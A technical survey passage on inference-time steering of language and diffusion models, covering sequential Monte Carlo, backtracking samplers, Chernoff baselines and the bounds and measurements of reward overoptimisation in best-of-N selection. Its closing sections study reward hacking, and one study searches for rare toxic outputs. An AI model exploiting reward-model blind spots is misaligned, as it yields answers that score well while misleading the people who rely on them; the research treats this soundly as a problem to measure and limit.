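Errors in a reward model learned from comparisons carry over into the value function. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if P is the probability that people prefer one response to another, the first response's reward minus the second's is log(P/(1 − P)). *PITA* can therefore express the soft value of a prefix using preferences between its possible completions and one fixed completion. The fixed completion's reward shifts the values of all candidate tokens equally, so it cancels.

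The training loop generates a partial response with the current steered policy and then completes it several times with the reference policy. One completion is greedy and is the fixed comparison. A network learns to predict how often the other completions beat the greedy one. The loop then updates the steered policy with the new predictions and repeats.

In practice, PITA uses an approximation that loses some of the benefit of soft values. The exact formula averages an exponential over completions, but PITA's network predicts only the average preference, which PITA then puts into the formula as if it were certain. In the example with tokens a and b, if the fixed completion has a reward of 0.6, token a gets a probability of about 38% under this approximation, almost the same as under plain expected reward.

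| Method on grade-school maths (GSM8K), Llama 3 8B | One answer | Majority of 8 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 69.1% | 85.8% | 0 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |
| Q#, with true right/wrong labels | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q#, with a learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |

Q# is an earlier method that learns soft values from known rewards. PITA came close to Q# on single answers without seeing the true labels, while Q# with a learned reward model did worse than the unsteered reference policy. But PITA moved more than twice as far from the reference policy as either version of Q#, and its advantage almost disappeared when the final answer was chosen by majority vote among eight samples. The preferences also came from another language model, not from people.

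Bobbili and colleagues ran a second test in which a model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On the largest graphs, the reference policy succeeded 33% of the time, PITA 99.9%, and controlled decoding with plain averages 99.5%. Because the reward was pass/fail, the formula predicts a small difference between averages and soft values.

### Reweighting many partial outputs

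The methods so far extend a single partial response and depend on accurate prefix values. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC), a family of algorithms long used in statistics and robotics, keeps N partial responses, called particles, and directs more computation to the promising ones. Each round has three steps.

1. Extend every particle by one token or block drawn from the reference policy.

2. Give each particle a weight of exp((V(new) − V(old))/β), where V is the estimated soft value before and after the extension.

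3. Draw N particles from the current set with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Strong particles are usually copied and weak ones usually disappear.

In the earlier example, about half the particles begin with a. The ratio of their weights to those of particles that begin with b is 74.7 to 20.1, so about 79% begin with a after resampling. The last round uses the actual reward instead of an estimate, so the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, even when the intermediate values are wrong. However, poor values can require far more particles.

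Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues applied this version to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Their "twist functions" estimate exp(V/β). They tested the method by searching for rare failures, namely toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. Plain sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. SMC with learned twists eventually produced samples close to the target distribution. When the twists were also used to choose the tokens, this took orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

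The method of learning the values made a large difference. On a similar task with a smoother target, Zhao and colleagues' training method, which contrasts prefixes from good samples with prefixes the model currently tends to produce, brought single-path steering to within 1.11 nats of the target. Training a classifier to predict the final outcome from each prefix left a gap of 3.24 nats. Updating the model's weights with reinforcement learning left a gap of 0.98 nats. These results also date from before 2025.

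Later studies tested sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) on larger models. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMC with best-of-N at N = 32 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, running each method 100 times per problem. SMC was more accurate on most of the problems. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies SMC to language models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in gradually, using the model's own confidence in place of a reward. Using four particles instead of one raised the average benchmark score of LLaDA-1.5 from 49.3 to 52.1 and that of Dream-7B from 51.9 to 56.4.

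### How small errors compound

With exact values, the factors in the next-token formula cancel along the response. Each step subtracts the V(s) that the previous step added, so only the final reward and Z remain. Estimated values usually break this cancellation, because the value of a prefix no longer agrees with the values one token later.

Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect with the digit strings. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last digit is 1, and otherwise exact. Steering then picks 1 with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In 100 digits this adds about 2.4 extra 1s, which is hard to notice because the count normally varies by about 5. In 10,000 digits it adds about 238, while the normal variation is only about 50, so the output distribution barely overlaps with the target. In general, the distance from the target grows at least in proportion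 to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

A delay in the value function can do as much damage. In another of their examples, the value function reacts to each token one step late, so all the candidates for the next token have the same value. The steering therefore has no effect, and the output is an ordinary sample from the reference policy.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not compound if the estimates are exactly right for some other reward, because the factors then cancel as before. A network fitted separately to each prefix rarely has this property. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee good samples if the soft values are only known to have a small mean squared error, which is what standard training aims for.

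Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how much error per step is tolerable. They measure the Bellman error, the mismatch between a prefix's value and its average value one step later. For a response of T steps, a relative error of order 1/T lets SMC run in time polynomial in T, but larger errors make the running time exponential in the worst case. The threshold depends on T because errors can multiply across steps. Over 1,000 steps, a 1% error per step can grow to a factor of about 21,000, but a 0.1% error grows only to about 2.7. Zhu and Lu treat whole sentences as steps, which keeps T small. They also prove that following a single steered path can't come arbitrarily close to the target unless the values are perfect.

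### Going back to fix mistakes

In the delay example, the value function is no help in choosing the next token, but it does show whether the previous one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use such late information in an algorithm called VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), which can delete tokens as well as add them. At a prefix s, it gives each option a weight:

- adding token v has weight π_ref(v|s)·W(sv);
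- deleting the last token has weight W(s).

Here W is the estimate of exp(V/β). Half the time the algorithm stays where it is, which makes the walk converge. Otherwise it picks an option with probability proportional to its weight.

The weights are chosen so that errors in the intermediate values cancel. Multiplying both weights by π_ref(s) doesn't affect the choice of move, and it makes the weight for moving from s to sv equal to π_ref(sv)·W(sv), the same as the weight for moving back from sv to s. In a random walk with matching weights in both directions, the long-run share of time at each point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete response y has only one connection, back to its own prefix, with weight π_ref(y)·W(y). If W(y) is exactly exp(r(y)/β), the complete responses that the walk visits follow the tilted distribution, however wrong the intermediate values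 are.

Poor intermediate values slow the walk. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the walk needs about H²·(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a response of length H, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may also stop at an unfinished response and have to restart, which raises the total to about H³, although a known modification brings it back to H². For a response of 1,000 tokens handled one at a time, H² is a million steps, while ordinary generation takes a thousand. Dividing the same response into 20 blocks of 50 tokens reduces H² to 400. Without an exact final reward, the walk cannot converge to the target, and the guarantee is much weaker.

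Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small models and short outputs. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's distribution of test lengths had about 24% less error than token-by-token steering's, and the tests were about as varied. On 32-token sentences that avoid the letter "e", a language model rated VGB's output more coherent, even though the only value function was a rough estimate of how likely the model was to break the rule later. The researchers say that the improvements mostly required extra computation.

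*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) later showed that VGB belongs to a larger class of random walks that can return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that fill in blanks in any order, where going back means blanking out a token again. It finds that the adapted method still converges quickly when the value estimates are off by substantial factors.

SMC can also tolerate imperfect values, and it runs in parallel. Golowich and colleagues prove that the distance between its output and the target, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most

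H · √(C·(D + 1)/N).

C is the largest factor by which exact steering raises the probability of any next step, and D measures the average error in the values. The running time grows in proportion to H if all the particles run at once, compared with H² for VGB, which has to take its steps in order. But with 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect values, the bound requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Part of this number reflects a weakness of SMC rather than a loose bound. Golowich and colleagues show that even with perfect values, when single-path steering would be exact, SMC needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H. They remove this flaw by adding a rejection step to each round.

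Their experiments also raise doubts about whether closeness to the tilted distribution is the right goal for problems with checkable answers. When they made one language model imitate its own behaviour under a different prompt, value errors were a good predictor of SMC's distance from the target, consistent with the theory. On the maths problems, more accurate values did not lead to more correct answers, and larger value errors often went with a higher share of correct answers. This may be because an overconfident value function concentrates the particles on a few strong solutions, which distorts the distribution but can still produce the one correct answer a maths problem needs.

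## How are image and other diffusion models steered?

Diffusion models generate images, protein structures and sometimes text by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. A network learns to predict the clean original from a noisy version. At each of T steps, the program computes this prediction, moves the current state part of the way towards it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Each step is therefore a random draw, usually from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the computed point. The reference policy consists of a distribution over the initial noise y_T and a distribution π_ref(y_{t−1}|y_t) for each step down to the finished sample y₀. Multiplying the probabilities from these distributions gives the probability of a path from noise to sample, just as multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a text.

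### Tilting each step

The target is still the tilted distribution over finished samples. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give each noisy state y_t a soft value V_t(y_t), defined as for a text prefix but with finished samples in place of completions, and tilt each step by the change in value:

π_β(y_{t−1}|y_t) = π_ref(y_{t−1}|y_t) · exp((V_{t−1}(y_{t−1}) − V_t(y_t))/β).

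This is the next-token rule with a noisy state in place of a prefix. The distribution of starting noise must also be reweighted in proportion to exp(V_T(y_T)/β), because some starting noise leads to better samples.

A program cannot list every possible next image the way it can list every possible next token. But unlike a partial text, each noisy state comes with the network's prediction of the finished sample, and an ordinary reward model can score that prediction. This gives a rough estimate of the soft value without any training.

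The prediction is an average over possible outcomes, so its score can be misleading. If a noisy state could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, the average is a blur of both, which may score badly even though either outcome would score well. One alternative is to train a network to predict exp(r/β) from noisy states. Another is to finish denoising each state several times and average the results, but *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes such estimates as unstable and high in variance.

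### Following the reward's gradient

If the steps are small, the soft value is nearly linear over a single step. Let g be its gradient, the direction and rate of its steepest increase. Multiplying a Gaussian with variance σ² by exp(g·y/β) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by σ²g/β. So the program can approximate the tilted step by adding this shift to the usual step. With σ = 0.2, a gradient of 1 and β = 0.2, the shift is 0.2, or one standard deviation.

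Gradient guidance needs a differentiable reward, which rules out many scientific rewards, such as programs that simulate how a drug molecule fits into a protein. It also does not directly apply to tokens or DNA letters, which cannot change by a small amount. It is also slow, because every step requires backpropagating through the reward model and the generator.

In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute steering takes on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator that is now several years old. They steered with ImageReward, a model of human preference, and used GenEval to test separately whether images match their prompts. Their own method, in the last two rows, steers a population of samples.

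| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.67 | 20 s |
| Population of 4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 8.1 s |
| Population of 4 with gradients | 0.56 | 1.29 | 55 s |

Gradient guidance raised the score it was following but barely changed the separate test.

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) reduces computation by stopping the gradient at one block inside the generator instead of carrying it through the whole network. On two FLUX.2-klein image models, it took 30–65% less time than gradient-based and candidate-based alternatives and reached the highest target reward in every setting.

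### Keeping the best of several next steps

A sampler can steer a diffusion model without gradients by drawing several candidates for the next state and comparing their values. In *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw M candidates from the reference step, pick one with probability proportional to exp(V/β), and repeat until the sample is finished. In practice they usually keep the candidate with the highest value. They recommend M between 5 and 20. The method multiplies the running time by about M, or the memory if the candidates run in parallel.

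This is blockwise decoding applied to denoising steps. It works with any reward the program can compute, and Li and colleagues used it for images, small molecules, DNA and RNA. But the number of candidates limits how far each step can steer the state. If the value is linear over a step, keeping the best of 5 candidates moves the state an average of 1.16 standard deviations in the direction that increases the value, and keeping the best of 20 moves it 1.87. An average shift of three standard deviations would take nearly 500 candidates. The method also depends heavily on its value estimates, because it discards the other candidates at every step and cannot return to them.

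### Steering a population

Feynman–Kac steering, developed by Singhal and colleagues, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) in which the particles are noisy samples. The reward model scores the finished sample predicted from each particle. In their image tests, the method resampled at only a few of the 100 steps because neighbouring states differ little.

The weights can follow any rule as long as their product along a path is exp(r(y₀)/β). The standard choice bases each weight on the change in estimated reward since the last check. This penalises a particle that reaches the maximum reward early, because its reward cannot rise further. Singhal and colleagues therefore also tried weighting particles by their highest reward so far, with a correction at the end. This gave better GenEval scores but less varied images.

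On GenEval, across four Stable Diffusion models, choosing the best of four independent samples achieved between 77% and 97% of the gain from steering four particles. Steering helped far more when the desired property was rare. For a text diffusion model that produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, steering eight particles raised the rate to 64.7%, whereas eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2.4% of the time.

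Population methods fail when a few particles take nearly all the weight. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Four particles with weights 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 have an effective size of about 1.1, so resampling mostly produces copies of one particle. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reports that the effective size falls rapidly as the number of steps and the dimension grow. A smaller β makes this worse, so Uehara and colleagues prefer step-wise selection when the only aim is the highest reward. They consider the choice less clear for moderate β, where a population has the advantage of dropping poor samples altogether.

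*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) restores some variety by moving the copies apart after resampling, using random moves that preserve the target distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier cause of the lost variety. If good paths are rare under the reference policy, most particles are already in poor regions before the reward can affect them. The method learns an estimate of exp(V/β) and uses it to choose the sampling steps. With perfect estimates, all particles would have equal weight. In both text and image generation, the method did better on the main objectives than other inference-time methods with the same budget, but it required training.

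### Designing proteins

Gradient-free steering suits protein design because many of the rewards come from simulations. Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering*, applied it to RFdiffusion, a model that generates protein backbones. They wanted to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. To score a noisy state, they took the predicted final backbone, used a second model to propose an amino-acid sequence for it, refined the structure and computed its binding energy.

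Across five targets, steering with 20 particles increased the share of designable binders by 89.5% compared with unsteered generation. A design counted as designable if another model, Boltz-2, predicted that it would fold as intended and bind favourably, so this is a computational result, not a laboratory one. Binding energy correlated strongly with designability even without steering, so generating 20 unsteered designs and keeping the one with the best binding energy might have achieved part of the gain. Starting to steer later gave higher final rewards, probably because early scores are unreliable.

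*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons et al., 2026) compared steering with simple selection for predicting the structure of the protein calmodulin with Boltz-2. The reward was similarity to the known structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 reward queries, steering averaged about 0.55 and selection about 0.60. With 1,000, steering reached about 0.73 and selection stayed at 0.60. Steering uses queries on unfinished structures, so it can run only a few particles when queries are limited. But more queries could do little to raise selection's score in this test, because it always returned the top tenth of its samples and the score was their average. A third method, which searches for good starting noise among mixtures of earlier successes, beat both and levelled off at about 0.81.

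### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

A program can also apply rejection sampling to single steps, accepting a next state with probability exp((V̂ − R_max)/β), where V̂ is the state's estimated value. This samples exactly from the step distribution tilted by V̂, but it can take many draws. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, β is 0.1, and every candidate state has a value near 0.3. The acceptance probability is then about e⁻⁷, so the program needs about 1,100 draws on average to choose among candidates that are almost equally good.

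Any ceiling above all the candidates' values would give the same distribution, because the constant cancels. In this example, a ceiling of 0.35 would reduce the average to 1.6 draws. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to predict a suitable ceiling, called a baseline, from the current state. At inference time the method needs only black-box access, meaning that it draws next states without using weights, gradients or probabilities. But it must see and restart from intermediate states, so an API that returns only finished images would not be enough.

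If a candidate's value exceeds the baseline, its acceptance probability is capped at 1 and the method selects it too rarely. The user therefore sets δ, the maximum allowed probability that a candidate exceeds the baseline. A lower δ gives more accurate samples but requires more draws. The baseline is b(y_t) + τ, where b is a prediction and τ is a safety margin. Let X be the next state's value minus b(y_t), with values measured in units of β.

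1. Collect states that the steered process reaches, draw next states from the reference policy, and compute X for each.

2. Use Chernoff's inequality, P(X ≥ τ) ≤ e^(−λτ)·E[e^(λX)], which holds for any λ > 0. Setting the right side equal to δ gives τ = (log(1/δ) + log E[e^(λX)])/λ.

3. Choose b and λ to minimise J = (log E[e^(λX)] + log E[e^(−λX)] + 2·log(1/δ))/λ. A small J means that b predicts the next value closely.

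Training starts with the noisiest step because each baseline changes which states the process reaches later. If X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and δ is 0.1, the margin is 0.43 and the program accepts a typical candidate about 65% of the time.

#### The guarantee

Madhow and colleagues bound the total-variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, between their samples and those of exact step-wise rejection sampling. It is at most

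(2δ/(1 − c)²) · Σ_t exp(J_t + 2ε),

where J_t is the lowest achievable J at step t, ε covers the error from finite training data, and c < 1 is the largest share of candidates that exceed the baseline at any state. The dimension of the sample does not appear explicitly. If X varies by about σ, then J_t is at most 2σ·√(2·log(1/δ)), so the bound goes to zero as δ does, while the number of draws grows only slowly.

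The bound gives little information at the values of δ used in the experiments. Total-variation distance can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out. Because J is never negative, the bound is at least 1 after a single step at δ = 0.5 and reaches 1 within five steps at δ = 0.1.

A second bound covers errors in the value estimates. It multiplies their overall root-mean-square size by e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, that factor is about 11,000.

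#### The experiments

Learnable Chernoff Baselines reduced model queries the most on a toy problem in two dimensions. The reference distribution had 95% of its mass in one Gaussian cluster and 5% in another, and only points on the far side of the smaller cluster, about 0.1% of the total, earned a reward. At β = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, Learnable Chernoff Baselines used 5.5 times as many queries as ordinary sampling. Step-wise rejection sampling used 69 times as many as ordinary sampling, or 12.5 times as many as Learnable Chernoff Baselines. Best-of-40 gave similar-looking results with about 7 times as many queries as Learnable Chernoff Baselines. Madhow and colleagues chose 40 by comparing plots, and matching the share of rewarded points took best-of-45.

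All three fell well short of the true target. Best-of-45 finds a rewarded point about 5% of the time, while the exact tilted distribution has about 14% of its mass on such points. Madhow and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the value estimates. With a looser δ of 0.3, running their method three times and keeping the best result closely matched the target but took 10 times the ordinary computation. Whole-sample rejection sampling would give an exact result without training, but it would need about 127 draws.

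A second experiment used LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and a single prompt that asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. The reward was the fraction of those letters that were correct, and δ was 0.5.

| Method | Average reward | All three correct | Model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.766 | 52.0% | 32 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 74.6% | 64 |
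| Chernoff baselines, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 74.2% | 38.7 |
| Chernoff baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 81.8% | 51.0 |
| Step-wise rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83.2% | 403.2 |

The method thus roughly matched or beat best-of-2 with 20–40% fewer queries. But training the value and baseline networks took 7,500 sampled responses to this one prompt. The savings over best-of-2 would offset those samples only after roughly 9,500 outputs at β = 0.3 and 18,000 at β = 0.1.

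Madhow and colleagues also compared their method with SMC at β = 0.1, using the same value estimates. Their method came closer to the reward distribution of exact step-wise rejection sampling at every population size they tried. They counted the compute for all of SMC's particles but used only one particle, which is reasonable for a user who wants a single answer.

Training can carry over to new prompts if they are similar. In a third experiment, Madhow and colleagues trained on 410 requests to complete a polite refusal and tested on 102 others, scoring the results with a learned reward model. With 1.75 times the compute of a single draw, the method raised the reward by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for best-of-2, which uses twice the compute. Randomly mixing single draws and best-of-2 to use the same average compute would raise it by only about 0.41. With 1.3 times the compute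 of a single draw, the method raised the reward by 0.36, while the random mixture would raise it by about 0.16.

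## Why does drawing more samples eventually make the chosen answer worse?

Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them 0.9. Another 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 1. The remaining 94.9% are worthless and score 0. The reward model is therefore right about 999 of every 1,000 responses.

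Best-of-N returns a good response when at least one draw is good and no draw falls in the blind spot. This has probability 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

| N | Good response | Blind-spot response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 77 | 91% | 7% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
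| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to about N = 77, extra draws help because the main risk is finding no good response. After that, the main risk is drawing a response from the blind spot, which outscores every good one. By about N = 3,000, the chosen response is no better than a single draw, even though the average score keeps rising throughout.

This pattern is called *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. The reference policy is the same in every row of the table, so selection alone causes the decline, without any attempt by the language model to fool the scorer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true reward starts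 to fall.

### A limit on every selection rule

Huang and colleagues set up a framework for asking how much harm an imperfect reward model must do. An algorithm can draw responses from π_ref, and for each one it sees the score and the response's probability under π_ref. The quality of the reward model on a prompt is its mean squared error over the reference policy's responses,

ε² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²], with y drawn from π_ref.

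In the example, only the blind spot contributes to ε², so ε² = 0.001 × 1² = 0.001 and ε ≈ 0.032. An algorithm's regret is the average true reward of a good comparison policy π* minus the algorithm's own average true reward.

The other quantity that matters is the *coverage coefficient*,

C = E[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π*.

C is small when the reference policy often produces the responses π* would produce. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses are good, and π* is the reference policy restricted to those. Then π* makes each good response 20 times as likely, and C = 20.

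Coverage matters because ε² is the average squared error under π_ref, while the regret depends on errors under other distributions, such as π*. If Δ is the size of the reward model's error on a response, then the average of Δ under π* equals the average of (π*/π_ref)·Δ under π_ref, which is at most √(C·ε²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, this bound is 0.14, more than four times ε.

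No algorithm can avoid an error of this order in every case. Suppose the reference policy's responses fall into 20 equally likely groups, and the reward model scores everything 0.5. The true reward is 0.64 for one group and 0.5 for the others, so the mean squared error is 0.14²/20, or about 0.001 again. Since the scores are the same whichever group is better, any algorithm has some group that it picks at most 5% of the time. If that group is the good one, the regret is at least 0.13, no matter how many samples the algorithm draws.

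Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for every reference policy. For any algorithm, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the reference policy allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with error at most ε² for which the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, this gives 0.035, which is a worst case. In the blind-spot example, a rule that discarded every response scoring above 0.95 would get close to zero regret, but no one could tell from the scores that they should adopt it. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds may be pessimistic, because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

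### The two terms in the best-of-N bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, and N at least a constant times C·log(1/ε), Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The risk of missing good answers shrinks with N, roughly as C/N. By Markov's inequality, π* puts at most C/M of its probability on responses that it makes more than M times as likely as π_ref does. For the remaining responses, about M·log(1/ε) draws are enough for rejection sampling to imitate π*, with a failure probability of about ε. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring draw, so its score is at least as high as that of the draw rejection sampling would accept. Setting N = M·log(1/ε) turns C/M into C·log(1/ε)/N, which is C/N up to the log factor.

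The part that grows with N, √(N·ε²), is the loss from exploiting errors in the scores. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then bounds the average error in the chosen response's score by √(N·ε²).

The choice of N affects both risks. If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms are equal at N = (C/ε)^(2/3), where each is C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). The regret therefore shrinks like ε^(2/3), more slowly than the ε in the lower bound. Halving the regret would require cutting ε by a factor of about 2.8 instead of 2.

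Huang and colleagues show that this is a limitation of best-of-N, not of the proof. For every N, there is a problem with modest C on which best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), and on some problems its regret grows like √(N·ε²). Their own selection rule, inference-time pessimism, matches the lower bound up to a constant.

Best-of-N does much better under *uniform coverage*, where even the largest value of π*/π_ref is bounded. Call that maximum C∞. Each draw can then stand in for a draw from π* with probability 1/C∞, so all N fail with probability at most e^(−N/C∞). An exponential replaces the slow C/N term, and the bound becomes a constant times

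e^(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²).

Taking N = C∞·log(1/ε) reduces the regret to about √(C∞·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor, which restores the rate ε. In the example C∞ is also 20, so the formula gives N ≈ 69, close to the true optimum of 77. The two terms predict the size of the regret less accurately. At N = 69 they add up to 0.29 before the unspecified constant, while the actual regret is 0.08.

C∞ can be much larger than C. Suppose π* puts 0.1% of its probability on brilliant responses that the reference policy writes once in ten million draws. These responses are 10,000 times as likely under π* as under the reference policy, so C∞ is 10,000, but C only rises from 20 to about 30. Huang and colleagues expect gaps like this to be common in language models. The gap disappears on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, because the best policy can then raise the probability of every right answer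 by the same factor. For maths problems marked on the final answer alone, best-of-N may therefore be close to optimal if N is chosen well. Choosing N well is hard because the right value depends on ε and C∞, which vary from prompt to prompt and can't be observed.

### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

Many reward-model errors never cause a decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true reward. Drawing more samples then keeps improving the chosen answer, but by less than the score rises.

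So a decline needs another kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame reward models that fail on text unlike their training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true over the range of lengths it was trained on. With enough samples, the highest-scoring answer is then one far outside that range.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) distinguishes the cases by the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which the accuracy of best-of-N converges to as N grows. In the blind-spot example, the top contains only worthless responses, so the limit is zero. Under normal noise, the highest scores still go to the best responses on average. An ordinary accuracy test is a poor measure of this share because few of its responses come from the top of the range.

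Khalaf and colleagues state too general a theorem about how the average true reward of best-of-N changes as N grows. They claim that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average changes direction at most once, which would make the best N easy to search for. But if the example also includes one response in a million with a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 1.1, the average changes direction twice. It climbs to 0.82 at N = 77, drops to about 0.01 at N = 10,000, and is back up to 0.57 at N = 1,000,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises.

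### Measured declines

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then selected with those. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in true reward from best-of-N followed

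R(d) = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the reference policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the true reward fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger reference policy gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The main doubt about these results is whether one reward model is a fair substitute for people, since reward models may share mistakes that people don't make.

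Later tests on maths problems avoid that doubt because the correct answers are known. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K with several small language models and OASST, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192, accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single draw. With three larger reward models under the same conditions, it was between 4% and 13% higher than with a single draw. How soon accuracy starts to fall evidently depends heavily on the reward model.

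Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST reward model. Between its peak and N = 512, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the 2025 Skywork-V2 series, so the effect is not limited to the older OASST model.

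Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect use of the data can therefore do little better than pick the best of 2pM known responses, and the gain over the reference policy is at most

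σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K passes log(pM), further selection has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. Since K grows like log N for best-of-N, N should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

An experiment tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with N up to 8,192, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on M of its comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The highest gain at any N was close to linear in √(log M), with R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward models. For those models, a line in log M fitted almost equally well (0.990), but a line in √M fitted much worse (0.803). Gains therefore grow very slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only raises √(log M) from 2.5 to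 3.6. The good fit is a little surprising, because the theory ignores that real reward models generalise from one response to another.

In one robotics experiment, results got worse on one group of tasks but improved overall as more samples were drawn. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, sampled up to 75 candidate movements at a time from π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm, and used a physics simulator to choose among them. They deliberately put errors into the simulator. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. That drop is six episodes out of 50, and the researchers picked this group because it showed the effect. Over all 60 task variants, the flawed simulators still raised safe completion from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, compared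 with 49.8% for a perfect simulator.

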